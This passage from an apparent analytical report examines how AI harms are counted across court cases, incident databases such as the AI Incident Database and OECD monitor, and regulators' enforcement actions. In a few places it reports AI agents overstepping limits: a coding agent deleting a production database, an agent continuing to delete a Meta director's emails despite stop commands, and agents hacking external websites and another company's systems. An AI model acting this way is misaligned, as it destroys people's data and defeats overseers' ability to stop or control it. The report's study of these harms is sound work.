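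The researchers started from a list of policy problems that the law professor Ryan Calo drew up in 2017. They found no litigation about one of those problems, safety and certification, and few cases about jobs lost to AI.

### The order in which harms arrived

The table gives an early case of each kind, using dates from Assunção, Solow-Niederman, Yu and Hutson, and Chelle and Ahmad, among others. It dates Quintus, *Loomis* and *Mata* by court ruling and the other named cases by when the suit began.

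| Kind of claim | Early case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about an AI product | Fraud suits against Quintus Corporation | 2006 |
| Automated decisions by government | Oldest administrative cases in AI on Trial | 2014 |
| Risk scores in criminal sentencing | *State v. Loomis* | July 2016 |
| Injury by a self-driving car | *Nilsson v. General Motors* | January 2018 |
| Copying to train a legal search tool | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | May 2020 |
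| Discrimination by hiring software | *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | May 2022 |
| Copying to train generative AI | *Doe v. GitHub* | November 2022 |
| Made-up citations | *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 |
| Personal data used to train a chatbot | *P.M. v. OpenAI* | June 2023 |
| Defamation by a chatbot | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Mid-2023 |
| Death after chatbot use | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 |

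Court cases about autonomous software agents came even later. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over a break-in by its agents.

This sequence partly reflects how quickly each kind of harm can become a lawsuit. An author can sue once it is known that a developer copied a book, even if hardly anyone has used the model. A suit over a death can begin only after people have used the product, someone has died, and the family has found the conversations and a lawyer. Copyright claims would therefore tend to come first even if both harms had begun on the same day, so the date of the first suit does not show whether a harm is new or slow to surface.

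Suits linking chatbots to deaths also spread quickly. The seven complaints against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan lists were filed about a year after *Garcia*. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes an early wave of intellectual property cases followed by a new wave about mental health and self-harm.

### Choices that change the count

These totals all date from 2026, and they differ by a factor of more than fifteen.

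| Source | What it counts | Total | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Decisions about fabricated material, worldwide | 2,184 | October 2026 |
| Yu and Hutson | US federal opinions in which AI is central | 559 | April 2026 |
| J.S. Held | AI lawsuits, mostly American | 426 | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | US copyright suits against AI companies | 139 | August 2026 |

One important choice is whether to count filings or decisions. GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL* describes the George Washington University database, which follows cases from the complaint onward, whether or not they lead to a published decision. Its founder, Robert Brauneis, said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023) that anyone who waits for published decisions may be a year or two behind. Consistent with this, Yu and Hutson found only 44 opinions about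 generative AI, excluding those about AI used in court proceedings, at a time when more than 90 copyright suits against AI companies had already begun.

Counting decisions also gives extra weight to long cases. A suit that produces five opinions can appear five times, while one that settles early may not appear at all. Some rulings are also hard to find. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that many disputes over access to evidence end in interim orders, which are deep in the docket and poorly indexed. Counting filings has the opposite weakness, because a suit that fails within days counts as much as one that changes the law. The plaintiff in the copyright tracker's eightieth case, for example, had already dropped it.

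Researchers must also decide how to count overlapping suits. The copyright tracker counts every suit separately, even if a judge later merges it with others. Of the eight copyright suits that Solow-Niederman names, three against OpenAI were before one judge as related cases and two against Meta were before another. Counting each group once would reduce the eight suits to five disputes. The total also doesn't reflect the number of victims. A lawsuit by a coalition of nearly 400 local newspapers, which Copyhype (2026) reported in June 2026, counts as one, while the seven complaints filed against OpenAI on a single day count as seven.

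Combining databases can introduce further duplicates. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) drew its cases from several trackers, and five of its twelve entries about lawsuits overlapped with one another.

The definition of an AI case matters even more. Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* (2025) found 69 federal appeals court opinions since 2016 that mentioned AI, but AI mattered legally in only 27 of them. The George Washington database leaves out most patent disputes over AI inventions, while Yu and Hutson include them. Fisher Phillips' *AI Litigation Tracker* broadens the definition in another way, by counting cases about software that takes notes or records calls.

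Yu and Hutson concede that their search may have missed opinions that use words such as "algorithm" or "automated decision system". Those could include cases about benefits, bail or hiring, where the software is often older and goes by other names. Moffatt's case against Air Canada is borderline under any definition, since nobody established whether the chatbot used AI.

Investors' lawsuits are also hard to classify. *Securities Class Action Trends*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, counts 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025. Shareholders in these cases may have lost a lot of money, but often because of what a company said about AI rather than what an AI system did.

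How a count defines an AI case affects the apparent growth in litigation as well as the total. J.S. Held counted 62 new AI lawsuits in 2024 and 84 in 2025, a rise of 35 percent. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), relaying a count of 168 federal cases, gives 22 for 2024 and 94 for 2025, more than a fourfold rise.

The last choice is which countries to cover. In J.S. Held's *AI Disputes Monitor*, 93 percent of the cases are in the United States. That may reflect how much Americans sue, how many AI companies are based there, and which sources the firm can search easily. A count of only US cases would miss the suits that ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) maps in Canada, Britain, Germany, France, India, China, South Korea and elsewhere.

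Searches of US federal courts also miss state courts, where families have brought some of the chatbot cases. Even a database that covers both may have gaps. An anonymous tally on The AI Beacon, based on the George Washington database, counted 49 suits against OpenAI, ten of them outside the United States. Only four were California product liability cases over ChatGPT's answers, and one of those was from January 2026, so at most three could be from the seven complaints of November 2025. If the tally is right, the database either missed at least four of the seven or grouped several complaints under one entry.

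### One dataset under two rules

Leaving out the largest group in Yu and Hutson's data, "AI in Legal Proceedings", greatly changes what AI court cases appear to be about. This group covers cases in which AI was only a tool used in the litigation. Most involve a party who submitted AI-generated documents, and some are routine orders about whether lawyers may upload confidential files to an AI service. The table counts the opinions first with this group and then without it.

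| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the other 342 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | Excluded |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Under the wider rule, AI litigation is mostly about the courts' own paperwork. The narrower rule, applied to the same opinions, makes it mostly about intellectual property and raises the share of cases about harmful conduct, such as negligence, from about one in fifteen to one in nine.

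The paper accidentally contains the same experiment, because its text and summary table have different totals. The text gives 559 opinions, but the table calculates percentages from 469 and puts intellectual property first, at 28.8 percent, and legal proceedings second, at 27.1 percent. Only the legal proceedings count differs, with 217 opinions in the text and 127 if one works backwards from the table. Someone quoting the paper could therefore name either topic as the main subject of AI litigation.

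A stricter rule that counted only cases about harm to outsiders would change the ranking again. It would exclude most of the intellectual property cases and make consumer protection the largest topic. Companies that own AI products brought most of the intellectual property cases, often against a rival over a patent or a trademark. Only 29 of the 135 were suits in which people or companies accused an AI developer of training on their work. In consumer protection, at least 48 of the 86 opinions came from suits by people affected by AI.

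This last rule is the best for judging which AI harms reach court, because a patent fight between two dashboard camera makers provides little evidence of what AI does to anyone else. It also takes the most work, since someone has to read each case to see who sued whom and why. Counts based on keywords or a broad label such as "intellectual property" will overstate the share of cases that concern harm done by AI.

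### Are the courts too slow?

Even a large number of lawsuits may settle very little. Wilf-Townsend argues that US courts have been too slow to guide the AI industry. By late 2022, there was an obvious question about whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. Plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits by May 2026, but the most prominent, which the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, was still far from resolved in the trial court. In the first months of 2026, its docket grew from 1,082 entries to 1,266, mostly through disputes over evidence and procedure. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

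Wilf-Townsend thinks this delay affects who wins. While a case is pending, companies invest and customers come to depend on their products, so a ruling against the industry would do more and more economic damage. On most of the legal questions, a judge could write a plausible opinion either way, and few would choose the one that badly harms a large part of the economy. Delay can also discourage the use of AI. A hospital that doesn't know whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use one.

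The case against Ross Intelligence supports the complaint that courts are slow. A federal appeals court ruled against Ross in September 2026, more than six years after Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Ross had built a search tool, not a chatbot, and according to The Rio Times the court distinguished its product from generative AI, so the larger question about those systems is still open. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) predicted in February that the year was unlikely to bring final answers on training and copyright.

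But companies can learn from rulings that are not final. In June 2025, two federal judges in California issued the first detailed opinions on whether training a language model on copyrighted books is fair use. One of those cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was less than a year old. The judge accepted the training but not Anthropic's use of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Jones Walker thinks courts are converging on a rough rule that developers with lawfully obtained data have a strong defence and those with pirated data may not. An appeals court could still reject that rule.

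It is also hard to show that delay has skewed the results. Judges may have favoured developers on training because the legal argument was good, and nobody can know how they would have ruled in 2023. Wilf-Townsend, who has some sympathy for the view that training is fair use, is not arguing for a preferred outcome. The proposed remedies include faster court procedures, rules written by agencies, clear safe harbours and independent auditors.

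Court delays are a bigger problem for harms that reach court late. If the suit California filed in November 2026 took as long as the one against Ross, an appeals court would rule on it in the spring of 2033. One unusually long case is a poor basis for a forecast, and many suits settle well before an appeal. Still, for several years a count of decisions could include almost none about autonomous agents, even if lawsuits over them were increasing quickly.

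## Reading AI incident databases

Incident databases can pick up a new kind of harm much faster than courts, sometimes within days of the event. But a journalist first has to write the story, and then an editor or a computer program has to decide that the event qualifies as an incident. Two popular databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mainly on news. A third, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, sorts the AI Incident Database's entries into categories, so it can't independently confirm them.

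### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database through its website. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors leave out events where the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They do not investigate whether each allegation is true.

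Each incident gets one number, however many people it harmed, and later articles and lawsuits about the same event go under that number. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists one entry for Discord's moderation software, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and two entries for delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe a similar counting problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

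The database accepts only some near misses. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, the event counts. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. By the same reasoning, the database would usually leave out an AI agent that tried to break into another system and triggered its own automatic shutdown. Such events may be good evidence of what agents would do if the safeguard failed.

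The database puts dangers that have not yet led to any event in a separate category called "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of such reports built up in the two years after the database's launch because the definition of an incident was too "eventy" to include them. A count of incidents therefore leaves out most warnings, however serious.

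Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most active are current or former editors. Almost all the news reports are in English.

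### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a service that reads more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards those that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article in a group the same way, and the group gets the most common label. Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary, rates the severity and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

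The OECD monitor processes about 1,000 AI events a day and identifies around 10 incidents or hazards, although the document that gives these figures also gives an average of 30. By November 2026 the monitor had about 19,000 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference comes from hazards, which the monitor counts and the AI Incident Database mostly files as issues. Duplicates may also contribute, because the monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days and probably treats later ones as a separate event. A death that returns to the news a year later, when the family sues, could therefore appear twice.

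The software can also classify stories as incidents on weak evidence. One OECD entry concerns a claim that the AI model Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers. In its written reasoning, the software labels the information "unverified and anonymous", but it still classifies the story as an incident because it describes people losing their jobs.

The OECD says its entries are probably only a subset of all AI incidents and hazards. In November 2024 it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, a graph that spans that date partly reflects the change in method.

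### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker of 1,600 incidents, all from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and labels the cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker's makers warn that voluntary reporting inevitably produces some sampling bias and that they have not yet done a systematic validation.

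The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently labelled ten incidents, then settled their differences to produce a standard for testing eight language models. Several models agreed with that standard at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other on severity, type of risk and cause. But the experts had not agreed very well, scoring 0.31 on severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can match that score and still be a poor guide to whether serious incidents are becoming more common.

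### What the entries are about

The table shows how Atherton grouped the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026.

| Type of harm | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18.2% |
| Political influence operations | 25 | 16.9% |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 | 12.8% |
| Robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems | 18 | 12.2% |
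| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | 8.1% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8.1% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 | 7.4% |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | 7.4% |
| Policing, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions | 8 | 5.4% |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3.4% |

The incident record looks very different from the court record. Copyright, the largest subject of AI lawsuits, doesn't have a group of its own. Scams come first, although their victims can rarely sue because they don't know who the scammer is. The two records miss different harms, so a harm that is missing from one may be common in the other.

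Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often each harm occurs, and the political entries show why. Reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press for older cases. Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, and without them the group would tie with chatbots at 11. Atherton had made similar searches of Balkan news in the previous three months, and many of the health scams recorded in that period date from 2024.

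Few incidents in the database involve AI agents. Seven of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026, or 6.4 percent, were failures of agents or other software that acts on files and computer systems. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database. Five more were cyberattacks or other malicious uses, some of which also involved agents. The May to July figures combine the two groups, which made up 11 of 148 incidents. The combined share fell from 11 percent to 7.4 percent, but several notable agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off, and the Kosovo search increased the total.

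AI systems that pursue their own goals account for an even smaller share. The AI Incident Database shows MIT's categories for an older set of 988 incidents, about as many as the whole database held in spring 2025.

| MIT category | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 283 | 28.6% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26.4% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 | 22.2% |
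| Misinformation | 109 | 11.0% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 7.7% |
| Everything else | 40 | 4.0% |

Of the 261 safety incidents, 253 come under "lack of capability or robustness", which means the system didn't work well enough. That leaves at most 8 incidents for four other subcategories, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which could have anywhere from 0 to 8.

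Even this ceiling may be too low for loss of control, broadly defined. An agent that deletes a database against instructions may not be pursuing any goal of its own, and a classifier could easily label the event a lack of capability. The incidents are also old by the standards of AI agents. Only 22 of the 988 happened before a system's release, when developers test for this behaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory looks specifically for loss-of-control cases.

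### How news coverage skews the entries

The contents of AI incident databases change with journalists' interests. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student study published on the AI Incident Database's own blog, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) used software to group the database's reports by the similarity of their text. In 2015 and 2016 the main subjects were racist and sexist search results, robots and self-driving cars. After 2018, reports about robots declined sharply while those about self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019, attention had moved towards systems that affect many people, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 it moved to ChatGPT and other generative AI. The students suggest that reports about robots declined because journalists had changed their focus, which seems more likely than a sudden improvement in robot safety.

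The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found similar movement in a much larger collection. It sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and some declined. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. If privacy stories went from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would halve while their number rose by half.

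Coverage also depends on an outlet's country and political leaning. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and sort the negative ones into MIT's risk categories. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets covered them much less than other outlets did. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote about these risks more than any other category, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. The researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the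 results mostly describe free news.

Social and economic harms were the most common category in the news, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same category, never shows more than three such incidents in a year. This is probably because the AI Incident Database requires a specific event, and articles about jobs or electricity use often describe a trend or a prediction. The database's definition of an incident therefore excludes slow, widespread harms even when they get plenty of coverage.

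*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found problems with both the news coverage behind the OECD monitor and the monitor's labels. Ledford searched the monitor for American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600. The monitor had marked 35 percent of them as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its entries. Many of the 600 concerned entertainment, including the Hollywood strikes, which got heavy coverage whether or not actors and writers were more exposed to AI than other workers.

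The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and read the results. Ledford judged that 57 incidents, or 8 percent of the database, involved harm to workers, fewer than half of those that matched a keyword. A warehouse injury or a biased hiring program usually goes under a heading such as safety or discrimination, so someone who looked only at the tracker's social and economic category would miss most of the harm to workers.

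### Who answers for the harm

Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, and 4,743 reports about them, to see who responds after an AI system does harm. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports as official responses from the companies that built or used the AI, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were. In most of the others, a company had answered a question from a journalist or regulator, or someone else had reacted, such as a victim or a legislator.

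Incidents with a clearly responsible company were less likely than others to have a tagged response. The same organisation had both developed and deployed the AI system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which nobody could identify who developed or deployed the system were more likely to have one, making up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. About 80 percent of these anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

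In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their female classmates. The police had no images to use as evidence, and the victims had little legal recourse. One victim met legislators, New Jersey's lawmakers promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The harm apparently reached legislators in part because it was almost impossible to take to court.

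This is suggestive, but only 48 incidents had any tagged response, so 29 percent is about 14 incidents. The editors also began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, which may have inflated deepfakes' share. Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they draw their conclusions from comparisons between similar incidents instead.

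### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

The AI Incident Database's annual count rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, as quoted by RockCyber, a security blog. That is an increase of 55 percent. The count is the product of three things:

$$\text{count} = U \times r \times p$$

*U* is how much people use AI, *r* is the harm per use, and *p* is the pass-through rate. A 55 percent rise in any one of them would produce the same result.

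A 55 percent rise in the number of recorded incidents in 2025 could mean that AI became either less or more harmful per use. If people used AI twice as much and each harm was 20 percent more likely to reach the database, the count would have risen by 140 percent with no change in harm per use. A rise of only 55 percent would then mean that harm per use fell by about 35 percent, although total harm still grew by 29 percent. If use grew by only 10 percent and each harm was as likely to reach the database as before, the same 55 percent rise would mean that harm per use grew by 41 percent.

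Aviation safety experts can separate changes in risk from growth in use because they know how far people fly. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no equivalent unit that works for all systems. Miles driven would suit robotaxis, and completed tasks might suit agents, but much of the data on use belongs to the companies that run the systems. The lack of a measure matters especially for agents, because a fast-growing technology can produce more incidents every year even as each task becomes safer.

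The share of harms that reach the database has almost certainly changed too. Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to harm. Fewer reports entered the database in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limit on data collection.

The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing its incident count by the number of all news events about AI, and finds that incidents have become a smaller share. This is a better measure than the raw count, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI companies' share prices, the share would fall even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

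New editorial rules can also change the numbers. The second version of the guide by Atherton and McGregor, from October 2026, allows a campaign, such as a series of fake political videos, to have its own entry alongside entries for its individual events. It also adds labels for AI agents and coding assistants but does not require editors to apply them to old incidents. The number of entries with the agent label could therefore rise sharply, partly because the label is new.

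### What the databases are good for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident data, including preventing repeat accidents, discovering new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. Existing databases serve some of these uses much better than others.

AI incident databases work best for discovering new risks, because a single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment and carried on despite commands to stop. That one entry is enough to show regulators that they can't assume agents will always obey a stop command. It doesn't measure how often agents disobey, and the lack of such an entry wouldn't show that they always obey.

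The AI Incident Database was originally meant to prevent repeat accidents, with aviation as the model. This has been harder than in aviation, because air accident investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, while the database's editors mostly have news articles. Richards and colleagues found that even the five genuine company responses lacked the technical detail engineers would need. For some kinds of AI, official investigations or compulsory reports, such as those on automated vehicle crashes in the United States, can fill part of this gap.

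Researchers can also use the databases to compare how companies responded to two similar failures, or to decide where to run a survey, such as in a country with a cluster of reports. Pricing insurance is the most demanding use, since an insurer needs to know how likely a loss is and how large it will be. An insurer can use the databases to help decide what kinds of loss to cover, but would have to get the probability from its own records of policies and claims.

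## Reading regulators' enforcement records

A regulator can learn things that journalists and plaintiffs can't, because it can order a company to hand over documents. It can also act without a victim who has a lawyer. But each agency can enforce only certain laws, and its choice of cases also depends on the complaints it receives, how many investigators it can pay and who runs it. Its record of AI cases therefore reflects these factors as well as the harms AI causes.

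### How legal powers shape the cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brings most of its AI cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

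The FTC can act against a practice that is "likely to cause" harm before anyone has lost anything, when a private plaintiff in federal court would usually lack standing. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases as part of Operation AI Comply. One was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the FTC did not specify in its complaint whether anyone had posted one.

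The other four cases were about false advertising. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and three businesses had promised customers passive income from online shops. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) points out that these cases would have been unremarkable without the connection to AI. The FTC has pursued get-rich-quick schemes for decades, so the cases are better evidence that fraudsters now mention AI than that AI does a new kind of harm.

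According to the FTC (2023), the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition software in hundreds of stores, and it wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. The company had not told customers about the system, so few of them could have blamed it for the way staff treated them. The FTC had an extra legal basis for its case because Rite Aid was already under an order from an earlier settlement, as Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains. The company denied wrongdoing. According to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*, it had stopped using the software more than three years before the settlement, so the date of the enforcement action is years later than the harm.

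European data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data. In February 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the companion chatbot Replika to suspend its service in the country because of risks to children, as Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports. The Garante later fined Replika's developer, Luka, because it had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no system for checking their age. The articles that EDPB's *AI* lists for the case concern matters such as lawfulness, transparency and data protection by design, and none deals with how a relationship with a chatbot might affect a child. A researcher who sorted cases by the law broken would classify this one as a privacy case.

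### Complaints, budgets and politics

Agencies often learn of a harm the same ways everyone else does. The Garante opened its case against OpenAI on its own initiative after press reports about a ChatGPT bug on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It began another inquiry after people complained about deepfakes, and that inquiry led to a formal warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026).

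The same death can also appear in a private lawsuit, an incident database and an enforcement action, and a researcher who treats the three as independent will count it three times. For example, Joshua Enneking's family brought one of the seven complaints of November 2025. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, its attorney general highlighted Enneking's death, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026).

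An agency's budget limits what it can do about the harms it knows of. In 2024 the FTC had about $426 million to enforce competition and consumer protection law across most of the US economy. Comparing an advertisement with a product is cheaper than working out why a model behaved as it did, so an agency with few investigators has a reason to favour false advertising cases. It is hard to tell from outside how much this affected the FTC's choices.

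The effect of politics is easier to see. In 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to approve the Rytr case, which was about how people might misuse an AI tool. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, became chairman in January 2025, and that December the agency set the Rytr order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Yet it continued with the fraud cases about online shops. *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024, updated August 2025) reports that the FTC had won permanent bans in those cases by the time of the update.

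New leaders can also add priorities. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the statement as concerning alleged political bias. If cases about biased chatbots follow, their number will reflect the agency's interests more than how biased chatbots have become.

### Nine enforcement actions

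The table lists prominent AI cases and inquiries by the date the agency announced or confirmed them.

| Date | Agency and target | Legal basis | Harm alleged or under study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | FTC, Rite Aid | FTC Act, earlier FTC order | False accusations of shoplifting | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance |
| September 2024 | FTC, DoNotPay | FTC Act (deception) | False claims about legal services | $193,000 and a notice to subscribers |
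| September 2024 | FTC, three online shop schemes | Mainly FTC Act (deception) | False promises of income | Permanent bans in 2025 |
| September 2024 | FTC, Rytr | FTC Act | Tool for writing fake reviews | Settlement, which the FTC set aside in December 2025 |
| December 2024 | Garante, OpenAI | GDPR | Misuse of personal data, unreported breach, no age checks | €15 million fine, annulled in March 2026 |
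| May 2025 | Garante, Luka (Replika) | GDPR | Misuse of personal data, no age checks | €5 million fine, under appeal when announced |
| September 2025 | FTC, seven companies with companion chatbots | FTC Act (power to study an industry) | Effects on children and teenagers | Orders to supply information |
| June 2026 | Florida, OpenAI and Sam Altman | Product liability, negligence, state consumer law | Self-harm, violence, addiction, use of children's data | Lawsuit filed |
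| September 2026 | FTC, OpenAI, Anthropic and others | FTC Act | Risks to consumers | Investigation confirmed |

These nine cases are a selection, so their proportions mean little, but they show what agencies find easiest to pursue. All nine rest at least partly on consumer protection or data protection law. Most of the cases that reached a penalty concern false advertising or misuse of personal data, and four of the nine involve children's safety.

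The entries also represent very different amounts of evidence. The FTC conducted its companion chatbot inquiry under a power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The seven companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) has made formal accusations against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but a court still has to test them. Florida is asking for civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The complaint also alleges behavioural addiction and cognitive harm, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Politics may also matter, since Florida elects its attorney general and the office was on the ballot that November.

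A completed case can leave the legal question unresolved. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that Ireland's data protection authority had become the lead authority for OpenAI. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. A database would be wrong to still list the case as a €15 million fine, but deleting it would hide a real dispute about ChatGPT's training data.

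Official websites don't always preserve this history. After the court suspended the OpenAI decision in March 2025, the Garante removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Luka's penalty included publication of the Replika order, but Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025) states that this part would not apply during the appeal. Official websites may therefore contain less about companies that can afford to appeal than about those that pay at once.

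### Harms with no obvious agency

None of the laws in the table clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. The FTC could bring a deception case if the developer had exaggerated its safeguards, or an unfairness case if the break-in was likely to injure consumers, but both cases would be weak if the agent only disrupted the other company's servers. A data protection authority could act if the agent reached personal data. But the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure and to report most breaches within 72 hours, so the authority might focus on the company that was hacked, and its records could then attribute the break-in to that company's poor security.

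On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which may test how far its powers reach. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that the companies had recently disclosed cases of their agents going beyond instructions and hacking external websites. This is evidence that regulators may look into agents before a lawsuit succeeds. However, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS News and ABC News, found that neither outlet described the conduct under examination, so the investigation could turn out to be about misleading safety claims rather than what the agents did.

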